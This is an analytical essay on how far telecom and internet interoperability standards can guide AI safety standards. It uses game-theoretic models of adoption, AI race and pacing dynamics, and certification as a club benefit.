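# Interoperability Standards and Safety Standards: How Far the Telecom Analogy Holds for AI

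## What the two kinds of standard do and why they are compared

A technical standard is a published specification that many organisations follow so that they do the same thing in the same way. Some standards fix the dimensions of a shipping container or the signals a phone exchanges with a mast, while others set out how a company should manage quality or risk. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. Their paper, *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, uses the formal definition of a standard as a document that a recognised body has approved by consensus and that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics "for activities or their results". (Lawyers use the word in nearly the opposite sense, for an open-ended test such as reasonable care.) A specification can also become a standard without formal approval. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, give the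 example of CUDA, the computing platform for Nvidia's chips, which became a standard for training AI models through wide use.

An interoperability standard lets products from different makers work together. A safety standard limits harm from a product or activity, but usually burdens whoever follows it. People who write about governing AI want safety standards, yet many of them look for guidance to telecom and the internet, where the famous standards are interoperability standards.

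### Who writes standards, and who makes them stick

A standards body is an organisation that runs the procedure by which experts draft, argue over and approve a standard. These are the main ones for telecom, the internet and AI:

- ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) work through national members and cover a vast range of industries. Their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, dates from October 2017.
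- The ITU (International Telecommunication Union) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications.
- The IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force) writes the internet's core protocols. It has no formal membership, and anyone may join its mailing lists and meetings.
- 3GPP (the 3rd Generation Partnership Project) has specified mobile phone networks since 1998. Seven standards bodies from Asia, Europe and the United States run it with representatives of the industry.
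- The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, produced the Ethernet and Wi-Fi standards and now has a series on the ethics of AI.
- CEN and CENELEC write European standards, including those meant to support the EU's AI Act.
- Industry consortia are groups of companies, sometimes with academics or campaigners among them, that write specifications outside the older bodies. A recent one is the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in June to write criteria for checking AI systems. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Ericsson and Siemens are among its members.

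None of these bodies can compel anyone to follow the standards it publishes. The most direct way to make a standard binding is through law. A legislature can refer to the standard in a statute, which spares the regulator from drafting the technical detail. The EU has a milder option, the harmonised standard, which is a European standard made at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the relevant legal requirements. A company may comply in another way, but then it has to demonstrate compliance itself.

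Buyers can also make suppliers follow standards. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, describes how managers of software projects at the US Department of Defense cite a standard in the request for proposals, include it in the contract, and later judge the contractor's work against it. Multinational companies require their suppliers to meet standards in much the same way. Sometimes a government's purchasing power changes a whole market. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program. It became a customary requirement in the United States after an executive order and the purchasing rules that followed, without any treaty.

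All of these routes depend on somebody checking whether a standard has been met, which is called conformity assessment. It ranges from a company's own declaration, through laboratory tests, to an audit by an outside firm that issues a certificate. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) also includes accreditation, which means checking the organizations that do the assessing.

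### A phone and a risk assessment

In 2022 American mobile carriers were closing their 3G networks to make room for newer services such as 5G. *Plan Ahead for Phase Out of 3G Cellular Networks and Service*, a consumer guide from the FCC, the US communications regulator, warned that 3G phones would no longer make or receive calls, including calls to the emergency number 911. Some 4G phones would also lose calling because they lacked Voice over LTE, the method for carrying calls over a 4G network. None of these phones had broken, and the 3G phones still conformed to a standard, but the networks had stopped using it.

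This is a network effect, in which a product or standard becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it and less valuable as they leave. It also makes enforcement nearly unnecessary. No inspector had to track down the old phones, because calls on them failed. Mark Nottingham, who writes on internet governance, uses the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's idea of regulation by architecture to describe the same effect online. Nobody has to adopt an internet standard, and the IETF does not certify conformity, but once most others have adopted a standard, it limits what a newcomer can do.

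Suppose a company sells an AI tool for filtering job applications. ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on managing AI risks, includes guidance that covers harmful bias, but the company never reads it and skips the risk assessment. The tool still installs and ranks applications, and the customer may notice nothing wrong. If the tool ranks applicants with men's names higher because the employer hired mostly men in the past, the harm falls on the applicants it turned down, who were never the company's customers. Economists call this a negative externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who cause it. The assessment would have taken staff time, and skipping it had no immediate downside that the company could see.

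Roberts and Ziosi argue that AI standards that deal with externalities are not technologically necessary. Mueller and Yoo are much more hopeful about voluntary standards, but they also concede that some AI standards, such as one against algorithmic bias, will impose costs on the firms that adopt them without an immediate, tangible benefit. A company with biased hiring software still faces some risk, because discrimination law applies to the software as it does to a human recruiter, and a scandal can drive customers away. But those consequences arrive late and only if somebody discovers the bias, whereas a phone that doesn't meet interoperability standards fails on its first call.

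Telecom has both interoperability and safety standards, and a single phone can fall under both, so the contrast between them is not a contrast between telecom and AI. In *Achieving Global AI Governance*, Galmar, who worked as an engineer on 3G phones, recalls that the main public worry in those years was whether the electromagnetic waves from phones and masts harmed health. That worry led to safety guidelines and standards. A handset that broke an exposure limit could still place a call, so the network did not help enforce that standard.

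### What a standard is for and what it applies to

Writers on AI often run two questions together. One is the purpose of a standard, which may be compatibility or safety. The other is its object, which may be a product or a process. A process standard specifies how an organisation must manage its work, and its aim can be safety or something else entirely. Wi-Fi is a compatibility standard for products, while an exposure limit for phones is a safety standard for products. ISO 9001 is a process standard for quality management, useful to a buyer who wants consistent work from suppliers in several countries. ISO 26262 is also a process standard, but its aim is safety: it covers how carmakers manage the risk of dangerous malfunctions over a vehicle's life. (Cihon crosses the same two distinctions in his typology of standards.)

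The AI risk management standards discussed here are process standards with a safety aim. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on handling risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management system around it. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary document with a similar purpose. All three address the developer's conduct and affect the model's behaviour only through it.

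Wasi and colleagues take ISO/IEC 27001, the widely adopted standard for managing information security, as a precedent for AI, but they warn that it governs how a company organises its security work. Rules for AI must also cover what a deployed model does, and it may respond differently to prompts that nobody tried at the time of certification. A developer could therefore follow a process standard fully and still release a harmful model. The gap between complying with a standard and achieving its purpose is far smaller for a phone protocol, because testing a handset directly checks what the standard specifies.

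Wi-Fi and AI risk management therefore differ in two ways. If a lesson fails to carry over, the cause may be that safety doesn't motivate adoption the way compatibility does, or that a process is harder to check than a radio signal. Better audits might fix the second problem but not the first.

The word "interoperability" also causes confusion, because in AI policy it often means that one set of documents can satisfy different governments' rules, not that machines can connect. Wasi and colleagues use it in this sense when they call for "ISO-like interoperability protocols", which are machine-readable labels that report a system's bias, energy use and data sources. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* likewise speaks of making safety practices "interoperable across organizations, jurisdictions, and the supply chain". Companies that sell in many countries would benefit,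 since one assessment is cheaper than four, but only if they already have to assess their systems or have chosen to. A common format gives other companies no reason to start, because they have no duplicate paperwork to save.

AI has interoperability standards in the ordinary sense, though Roberts and Ziosi cite only a few, such as an ITU standard on fitting AI into telecom networks. They found comparatively little demand for such standards outside open-source models, and they attributed this to one company's system seldom needing to connect to another's. The spread of AI agents, which act through other companies' software, has since given developers more reason to want these standards.

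### How telecom entered the AI debate

The comparison began as an observation about power. DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (2018) explained why Beijing was putting so much effort into AI standards, and two of its reasons came from communications. First, a company whose patents are essential to a standard such as 5G collects royalties when others build equipment that uses those patents. Second, Chinese officials had long felt that others had set the rules of the global internet without China, and they did not want that to happen again with AI.

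A year later, Cihon warned that work on AI standards, then only beginning, might grow more contentious, as it had in telecommunications. He used 5G as his example, citing one estimate that the American firm Qualcomm held about 15 percent of the relevant patents and Chinese companies about 10 percent. The US government had blocked a foreign takeover of Qualcomm, partly because it feared China would gain influence over the 5G standard. Cihon advised AI researchers to get involved before the AI standards committees became equally political.

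This claim concerned who fights over the writing of a standard and left open whether companies would follow it. Cihon noted many of the analogy's limits in this first prominent use of it. He thought the incentives to agree on a common standard might well be larger in 5G than in AI, and he doubted that a safety standard for basic AI research would develop without a concerted effort from the field.

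Mueller and Yoo begin their case for private AI standards with the internet and mobile networks, where standards became the dominant way of governing the technology. They argue that this arrangement is better than the regulation actually on offer, though they do not call it ideal. One of their arguments is that the market sorts good standards from bad, and they cite Wi-Fi, which beat Bluetooth for connecting devices to a local network because it had greater range and speed. The example is sound, but the people choosing between Wi-Fi and Bluetooth stood to benefit from the range and speed themselves. A developer's choice between a strict bias standard and a lax one mostly affects other people, so there is little reason to expect the market to sort those standards in the same way without some further push.

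Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability*, go back further, to the International Telegraph Convention of 1865. Twenty nations agreed on common rules while the telegraph was still spreading, before incompatible systems could become established. They also describe how TCP/IP, the protocols on which the internet runs, prevailed over a rival model from a more formal, top-down process. They conclude from these and two cases outside communications that AI needs, among other things, shared definitions early and verification in place of trust. Others even propose institutions modelled on those in telecom, such as the "IETF for AI" in Communications of the ACM, and Galmar suggests that 3GPP's partner bodies take the lead on technical AI standards.

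Galmar gives evidence against his own model. He cannot recall any document from his years with 3GPP's specifications that assessed risks to society, and he now watches students struggle with smartphone addiction. The specifications achieved their purpose of getting phones to work everywhere, but that is little evidence of how well the same arrangement would limit harm. 3GPP's *Generations of Mobile Standards* reports no plans to specify AI models themselves, only how networks handle them.

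Sceptics object that AI is "not like a rail gauge", as Roberts and Ziosi put it. CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* questions whether technical governance is even a relevant idea if OpenAI, Google and Meta can function without interoperability standards. Some people looking for lessons have turned to other fields. The workshop behind the report by Narayanan and colleagues studied banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green buildings and medical devices, but not telecom. That choice proves nothing by itself, though one would expect it from people whose main concern was harm.

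Telecom and internet standards spread for several reasons, of which compatibility is only the most obvious. Early agreement, open procedures and large buyers who insisted on conformity may each have helped, and AI risk management could in principle have all three. Those who accept the telecom analogy and those who reject it may therefore both be judging too quickly. To see how well standards can succeed without a network effect, we need to look at standards that mainly protect people other than those who adopt them, and that a product works just as well without. We need to know what made companies follow those standards and whether harm fell when they did.

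## Game models of why firms adopt or avoid a standard

Whether a company adopts a standard often depends on what it expects other companies to do. Game theory models this by listing each party's options and what each party receives under every combination of choices. *International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) uses game theory to explain why different standards are governed in such different ways.

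Abbott and Snidal's main distinction is between two games. When a product has a network effect, the parties are in a coordination game, in which each does best by matching the others, though they may disagree about which option to choose. Ordinary externalities such as pollution create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all cooperated. Abbott and Snidal also separate externalities with a physical or technological source from those that government policy creates. For example, two countries that require different tests for the same machine raise costs for each other's exporters, even if both tests are sensible.

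Combining these distinctions gives four situations, and they expect each to attract its own mix of governance. The division of work between private bodies and governments depends on what each side wants and is good at. Whether the arrangement is national, regional or global depends on how far the problem reaches and which institutions can handle it. Cihon, who builds on their work, argues that the parties may need an institution to establish a standard where network effects operate, but their own interests then maintain it. If each party is tempted to defect, they need institutions both to establish the standard and to enforce it.

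Competition can weaken safety efforts by governments as well as by the companies they would have to regulate. Cihon worries about a race to the bottom in which countries compete to attract the AI industry, speeding up development without adding oversight to match.

### Three games for two firms

Suppose two firms must each choose between connectors A and B. If both choose A, firm 1 earns 3 and firm 2 earns 2, perhaps because firm 1 already makes parts for A. If both choose B, firm 1 earns 2 and firm 2 earns 3. If they choose differently, their products don't connect and both earn 0.

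Once both firms use A, firm 2 may wish they had picked B, but switching to B alone would cut its earnings from 2 to 0, so it stays without anyone having to check. Before the choice, though, each firm wants the other to give way. If they choose without talking, one equilibrium (a set of choices from which neither firm gains by moving alone) has each firm picking its favourite with probability 3/5. Their products then fail to match 52 percent of the time, and each firm earns 1.2 on average. Either firm would do better by agreeing to the other's favourite and earning 2. This is a good reason to have standards committees, and it also explains why people fight in them. The game predicts hard bargaining over which standard to adopt and very little defection afterwards. The winner might also pay the other firm to agree. If firm 1 pays firm 2 half a unit for accepting A, both end up with 2.5.

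In the next two games, each firm decides whether to adopt the only standard available. In the safety game, adoption costs the adopter 3 and gives each firm 2, perhaps because an accident at either firm would damage the reputation of both. In the assurance game, adoption also costs 3, but each firm gains 4 only if both adopt.

| Who adopts | Safety game (firm 1, firm 2) | Assurance game (firm 1, firm 2) |
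|---|---|---|
| Both | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Only firm 1 | −1, 2 | −3, 0 |
| Only firm 2 | 2, −1 | 0, −3 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The safety game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival adopts, a firm gets 1 by adopting and 2 by staying out. If the rival stays out, the firm gets −1 by adopting and 0 by staying out. Adoption leaves it 1 worse off either way, so neither firm adopts, although both would prefer the outcome in which both did. Because they agree on that preference, the firms have little to bargain about, but each would still have a reason to break a joint declaration to adopt.

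A penalty for staying out solves the problem if it is greater than 1. But the firm will multiply the penalty by its chance of getting caught, so if inspectors catch one defector in four, the penalty has to exceed 4. It has to be larger for a process standard that is hard to check, because an auditor who can't tell a real risk assessment from a pile of paperwork catches few defectors.

Repeated play can partly replace a fine. If the firms play every year, each can stop adopting for good once it discovers that the other has cheated. A firm that cheats then earns 2 a year until discovery and 0 afterwards, while an honest firm earns 1 every year. If discovery takes one year, honesty earns at least as much as cheating when the firm values next year's earnings at least half as much as this year's. If discovery takes four years, that threshold rises to about 84 percent. This weakens the deterrent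 for safety standards, because few safety failures come to light within a year and some never do.

In the assurance game, the best outcome is again for both firms to adopt, but each prefers to adopt only if the other does. Once both have adopted, neither wants to leave, since its payoff would fall from 1 to 0. But neither wants to go first, since a firm that adopts alone loses 3. Adopting is therefore worthwhile only if a firm thinks its rival is more than 75 percent likely to adopt. With many firms, this becomes the problem of critical mass, which has held back some internet security protocols.

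Bargaining can help a lot in this game. The firms could sign a contract that binds neither until both have signed, so neither risks the loss of 3. They might not need a penalty, only a reliable way to check that the other has adopted. In the safety game, the same contract would be worthless without a court or an inspector to enforce it, because a firm that knew its rival had adopted would still earn more by not adopting.

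### Network effects and lock-in

Compatibility looks almost self-enforcing in the coordination game, but in models of network effects, some firms prefer to stay incompatible and users can end up with the worse technology.

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, start from the telephone network but note that users can also benefit each other indirectly. A computer that many people own attracts more software, which makes it more useful to the next buyer. In their model, a buyer will pay up to r + v(y) for a product, where r is what the product is worth to that buyer on its own, y is the number of users the buyer expects on its network, and v(y) is the extra value of those users, which rises with y at a decreasing rate. Firms decide how much to produce given what buyers expect, and Katz and Shapiro look for outcomes in which those expectations turn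 out to be correct.

When products are incompatible, the same costs and tastes can lead to several outcomes. If buyers expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and so it dominates. When all the products work together, the only outcome is that the firms share the market equally, and they sell more in total than they would if only some of the products were compatible.

Compatibility is good for buyers but not for every firm. In the model, firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to resist it even when it would raise total welfare, because a common standard would let smaller rivals share the advantage those firms get from having many users. Firms with small networks tend to favour compatibility, sometimes even when it reduces total welfare. If a standard needs every firm's consent, the largest firm can veto it.

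Suppose firm 1 in the connector game is dominant and earns 4 whenever the products don't match, while everything else stays the same. Firm 2 still wants to match, but firm 1 now wants to differ, so no pair of choices is stable. Whenever firm 2 copies the interface, firm 1 has a reason to change it. A firm in firm 2's position may build an adapter, which doesn't need the other firm's consent. Katz and Shapiro mention a program Honeywell wrote in the 1960s that let its mainframes run software made for IBM mainframes.

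Firms may reject a compatibility standard that would benefit society overall, even if they act together and can compensate each other. Suppose full compatibility would add 5 to the firms' joint profits and 4 to buyers' gains, but would cost the firms 7. Society would be 2 better off, but the firms would be 2 worse off, so they would not adopt it. Safety standards have a similar problem, because part of their benefit also goes to people who don't make the decision. The problem is milder for compatibility because the firms capture a good share of the benefit, and compatibility needs little policing once they have it.

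Lock-in arises later, once firms have adopted a standard. Suppose two firms both use an old standard that pays each of them 2. A better one appears that would pay each of them 3 if both switched, but a firm that switches alone earns 0. Both may stay with the old standard indefinitely, because each would lose by switching alone. Two firms could agree by phone to switch together, but millions of users can't, and they usually have to switch one after another.

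Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied that gradual kind of switching. It is hardest on the early movers, because for a while they have few others to connect with. A market may therefore stay too long with an old technology, which Farrell and Saloner call "excess inertia". A market can also move to a new standard too readily, because the people who switch don't bear the losses of the users they leave stranded on the old one. They call this "excess momentum". Owners of 3G phones were stranded in this way in 2022, whether or not that switch came too soon. Farrell and Saloner also found that a temporary price cut can keep a competitor out permanently.

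Lock-in matters for the advice to standardise AI early, which Faveri and colleagues drew from the telegraph convention of 1865. Early agreement had a lasting effect on the telegraph because latecomers wanted to connect to existing stations. In the assurance game, early adopters similarly make it safer for others to join. In the safety game, however, a firm loses 1 by adopting whether or not its rival has already adopted. An early safety standard might save argument over definitions, but it gives the remaining firms no incentive to adopt it.

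### Cihon's four kinds of standard

Cihon uses the two games to classify standards. He calls a standard a network standard if adopters have their own reasons to match each other, and an enforced standard if it needs outside pressure or checking because adopters are tempted to defect. He then divides each kind by whether it applies to a product or to a management process.

| | Product | Process |
|---|---|---|
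| Network | Wi-Fi; the dimensions of shipping containers | ISO 9001 (quality); ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 (information security); ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 (software life cycle) |
| Enforced | Forest Stewardship Council paper; the EU's CE marking | ISO 14001 (environmental management); ISO 26262 (road vehicle safety); safety requirements for robots that work beside people |

The enforced standards differ in who enforces them. Outside auditors certify sustainable paper and environmental management. The CE marking shows that a product meets European safety, health and environmental requirements, and national regulators punish violations if problems arise. Carmakers need to follow ISO 26262 to satisfy safety regulations and import rules.

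The top right cell is the most useful part of the table for AI, because it shows that firms can benefit from process standards and may adopt them without pressure. A supplier that follows ISO 9001 becomes more attractive to buyers. Cihon writes that a process standard need not add a cost to every new product, and that many firms adopt such standards to learn good practices and become more competitive. Firms in 159 countries held nearly 40,000 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates in 2017.

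Cihon's classification of ISO/IEC 27001 as a network standard is open to dispute. A company with poor security may lose the records of people who never dealt with it directly, which is an ordinary negative externality. Cihon would probably reply that firms adopt the standard for their own benefit and that of their business partners. He notes that firms sometimes certify against network standards too, but he sees those certificates as signals that give access to the network's benefits, not as a guard against defection. In practice, the same certificate could do both. Whether a process standard counts as a network standard therefore depends on why companies adopt it, which can differ between industries and change over time.

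ISO 14001 is Cihon's best evidence that companies will sometimes pay to reduce harm to others. In 2017 it had more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, although certifying a single facility could cost upwards of $100,000. Companies paid partly to improve their reputation with environmental regulators. Economists call this a club benefit, meaning one available only to those who join the scheme, and it depends on audits to keep out companies that haven't earned it. But Cihon also says that ISO 14001 hasn't solved the larger environmental problems, and he takes this as a warning against expecting too much from AI standards.

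The same table explains why Cihon thought a safety standard for basic AI research would need a concerted effort from the field. It would be an enforced process standard that applied to work far removed from any sale. A buyer can ask a supplier for a certificate before signing a contract, but an experiment inside a research laboratory has no buyer to ask for one. Cihon's general rule is that the further the subject of a standard is from ordinary market transactions, the harder it is to motivate adoption without outside intervention.

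The reasoning is plausible, but the prediction is hard to refute, because any research safety standard that appears will have taken someone's effort to produce. The classification also leaves out the assurance game, in which firms would willingly follow a standard once enough of them had adopted it. Such a standard would need a push to get started, unlike Wi-Fi, but wouldn't need constant policing, as a pollution limit does. If AI safety standards are of this sort, the effort Cihon calls for might be needed only at the start.

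### Dilemma or assurance?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what would make AI companies cooperate on safety. By cooperation they mean that each company keeps investing an acceptable amount in responsible development while still competing in other ways. They worried that a company could gain ground by cutting that investment to move faster, pushing its rivals to cut theirs.

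They wrote the problem in a general form that covers both of the adoption games above. Let p be the chance, in one firm's estimation, that the other will cooperate. The firm receives a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects while the other cooperates, and d if both defect. It should cooperate when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

With the payoffs from the safety game, the condition becomes 2p − 1 > 2p, which no value of p can satisfy, so trust doesn't help unless something also changes the payoffs. With the payoffs from the assurance game, the condition becomes 4p − 3 > 0, which gives the threshold of 75 percent.

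The formula yields their five factors that favour cooperation. Firms are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other more, gain more from mutual cooperation, lose less when the other fails to reciprocate, gain less from exploiting a cooperative rival, or fare worse under mutual defection. In the assurance game, for instance, a refund of 2 to any firm that adopts alone would reduce its loss from 3 to 1 and lower the level of trust needed from 75 to 50 percent.

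Askell and colleagues consider the assurance game, or stag hunt, easier to solve than the prisoner's dilemma because any change that solves the dilemma also solves the assurance game, but not vice versa. That is right if a lone cooperator risks the same loss in both games, but in the examples here the losses differ. A fine of slightly more than 1 makes adoption the better choice in the safety game whatever the rival does. In the assurance game, a firm that expected its rival to stay out would rather pay that fine than lose 3. So a standard with a large upfront cost may still need a strong push, even if nobody would want to abandon it later.

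Askell and colleagues left open whether an AI race would produce a collective action problem, and how bad it would be. Their argument assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, and they acknowledge that latecomers often do better in other markets. Their deliberately loose definition of a collective action problem also doesn't settle which of these games AI developers face. It requires each firm to believe that defection is in its interest given what it expects the others to do, which can be true in either game.

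Later writers have been more definite, though mostly about rivalry between states. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the prisoner's dilemma behind the usual case for racing to build artificial general intelligence, in which racing is each side's best move whatever the other does. It disputes the payoffs, arguing that racing raises the racer's own risks and makes the opponent more likely to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about superintelligence, describing the contest as a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game. In this game, each state should race if the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced.

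*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and standard-setting as a coordination game. This is a sensible way to produce varied test scenarios, but it assumes which game firms face in each situation, which is what we want to find out. A safe practice that slows a company down is also a move in the capability race, so the same decision could be classed as a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

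What companies say in public doesn't settle the matter either. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, recount that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced their support. A firm in an assurance game would say this, because it really would slow down if the others did. But a firm in a prisoner's dilemma has every reason to say the same, since it also prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, and talk costs it nothing. The two would behave differently only after an agreement, when each believed that its rivals were keeping to it and had a chance to cheat unseen. (Critics suspect a further motive, that government intervention would protect the leading firms from competition.)

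Both games assume that the firms would be better off if they all adopted the standard. The debate over the two games tends to obscure the less hopeful possibility that they would not be. If a standard for the biased hiring tool cost each developer 3, brought the developers nothing and saved job applicants 10, the developers would be best off if none of them adopted it. They would face no dilemma among themselves, and more trust or better ways to coordinate would only help them agree not to adopt it. Askell and colleagues point out that when competition harms the public, producers face a collective action problem only if the outcome is also bad for them. The usual pairing of externalities with the prisoner's dilemma therefore works best when producers also suffer the harm, as polluters do when they breathe the air they pollute.

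### When developers bear part of the harm

Which game a developer is playing therefore depends largely on how much of the harm it bears itself. Suppose a firm that skips the standard in the safety game also faces an expected loss from lawsuits, departing customers or accidents on its own premises. If that loss is greater than 1, adopting is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the dilemma disappears.

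Askell and colleagues argued that drug companies, which also benefit from reaching the market early, don't generally race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers have moved more of the cost of failures onto them. They doubted that the same pressures were strong enough in AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, are too diffuse to attribute to one company. The largest harms could exceed what a company can pay, which would leave it little reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one a hundred times worse.

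When a disaster would strike all developers together, the game depends on how each firm's care affects the risk. If one careless firm is enough to cause the disaster, a careful firm gains nothing unless the other is careful too, and the game is the assurance game. If each firm's care reduces the risk whatever the other does, the game may still be a prisoner's dilemma. Knowing which case is closer to the truth for each kind of AI risk would be useful, because a verified mutual commitment could be enough to keep both firms careful in the first case but not in the second.

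Fudenberg and Koh have built the most detailed model of a shared disaster. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed rate slower than full speed. When the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk may grow as that firm gets further above it. Fudenberg and Koh call the alternative to racing "pacing". A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, while the leader stops at a chosen distance above the threshold and waits for the threshold or its rival to reach it. If both firms are at the threshold, they advance only as fast as it rises.

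The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in an assurance game, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects others to do. When the risk is high, only pacing is an equilibrium. Faster progress in safety and greater patience among the firms both favour pacing. But even safety research that advances almost as fast as the firms can go doesn't eliminate the racing equilibrium.

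A simple case shows how much risk two profit-seeking firms might accept. Suppose that the profits of two level firms would grow by 10 percent a year if both raced, and that safety advances at half of full speed. Pacing then gives growth of 5 percent a year with no risk of disaster. If racing carries a constant risk, the model implies that the firms gain by pacing together only when that risk is above 5 percent a year. At 3 percent a year, both would earn more by racing, although the chance of disaster within ten years would be about 26 percent. The firms know this risk but count the disaster only as an end to their own profits, leaving out what everyone else would lose. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also cared about those losses would find pacing easier to sustain.

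The model also makes the strong assumption that firms know the risk and respond to it correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a much simpler race. Participants played in pairs and chose in each round between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice increased a player's own chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round.

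The researchers had predicted that people facing a higher risk would play more safely. They found no significant difference between the groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent, and the players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. The best predictor was the opponent's previous move. Players were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead. These last patterns come from exploratory analyses of 338 participants playing for small stakes, so they are weak evidence of how a company's board would decide. Still, they cast some doubt on whether making a developer bear more of the risk will reliably make it careful, particularly when it thinks it is losing.

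If companies do respond mainly to each other, what they can see of their rivals' progress matters a great deal. Fudenberg and Koh extended their model to the case in which a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. The longer the delay between development and deployment, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts, and the harder it is to sustain pacing. A standard that required prompt disclosure of internal capabilities could therefore help even without limiting them. Somebody would still have to verify the disclosures, because a firm that had secretly pulled ahead would have the strongest reason to hide it.

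## Arguments that a costly standard can acquire a reason to join

In the safety game, each firm stays out because adoption costs it 3 and returns only 2. If only adopters received an additional benefit worth more than 1, each firm would adopt regardless of what its rival did, and the standard could spread almost as easily as a compatibility standard. So someone who wants to apply lessons from telecom to AI policy can concede that safety has no network effect of its own and still argue that customers, large markets, courts or insurers can give firms another reason to adopt.

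### A certificate as a club benefit

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash developed the best-known version of this argument in their research on ISO 14001. They treat a voluntary programme as a club. In economics, a club good is one that many people can enjoy at once but that a gatekeeper can keep from outsiders, like a film in a half-empty cinema. A factory that follows ISO 14001 may give its neighbours cleaner air for free. In return, the factory can show the certificate and benefit from its reputation among customers and regulators. A new member doesn't use up that reputation, so the club can keep growing.

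A club like this has to attract members and then stop them from shirking. Demanding rules make its certificate more impressive but discourage companies from joining, and if the club relaxes the rules to attract more members, the certificate means little.

Suppose the certificate in the safety game is worth 2 to any firm that holds it, and that for now only firms that do the work can get one.

| Who adopts | No certificate (firm 1, firm 2) | Certificate worth 2 (firm 1, firm 2) |
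|---|---|---|
| Both | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Only firm 1 | −1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Only firm 2 | 2, −1 | 2, 1 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the rival adopts, a firm now gets 3 by adopting and 2 by staying out. If the rival stays out, the firm gets 1 by adopting and 0 by staying out. Adopting is better by 1 in both cases, so the dilemma disappears without anyone paying a fine.

Firms can have a reason to get certified even if a certificate only takes customers from uncertified rivals and so wins no business once everyone has one. Suppose certification costs a firm 1 unit and moves 2 units of business to it from an uncertified rival, but moves nothing when both firms are certified. If the rival stays out, a firm that adopts gains 2 units of business and is 1 unit better off after the cost. If the rival adopts, a firm that also adopts avoids losing 2 units, so it is again 1 unit better off than if it had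 stayed out. Both firms therefore adopt, although neither gains any business from the other.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that only firms that do the work can hold the certificate. A firm could hold it and skip the work, saving the cost of 3 but giving up its own benefit of 2 from the work, for a net gain of 1. Complying is at least as good for the firm as cheating only if the chance of detection times the loss on detection is at least 1. If a cheat can lose only the certificate, worth 2, auditors must catch at least half of the cheats. If they catch only a quarter, the loss must be at least 4, so a cheat must also stand to lose something worth 2, such as a contract.

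Mueller and Yoo propose that the government add to that loss. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and it has already brought cases against firms that misrepresented what their AI could do. It could also act against a firm that falsely claimed to follow a standard. Adoption would remain voluntary, but firms that lied about it would lose more. The proposal is sensible, but it would not raise the chance of detecting a false claim, which is the harder problem when the standard concerns a process.

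Cheating can also feed on itself. Suppose buyers value the certificate at 2 when they believe that every holder does the work, and at proportionately less when they don't. If they think that a fifth of holders cheat, it is worth 1.6, and auditors must catch 62.5 percent of cheats to keep the others honest. If buyers think that half of holders cheat, the certificate is worth 1 and only certain detection would be enough. So a club with mediocre auditors might stay honest for years while its reputation is good and then decline quickly after a few scandals. (Whether certified companies actually behave better is an empirical question that the theory can't settle.)

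### Buyers who ask for proof

For a costly standard to attract companies, someone has to reward those that get certified, most likely their business customers. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) points out that a finished AI product is usually the work of several companies. One supplies data, another trains a general model, a third adapts that model to a task, and a fourth offers the result to users. Unless these companies trust each other's claims, each has to check the parts it buys, which requires an agreed measure of how those parts should perform.

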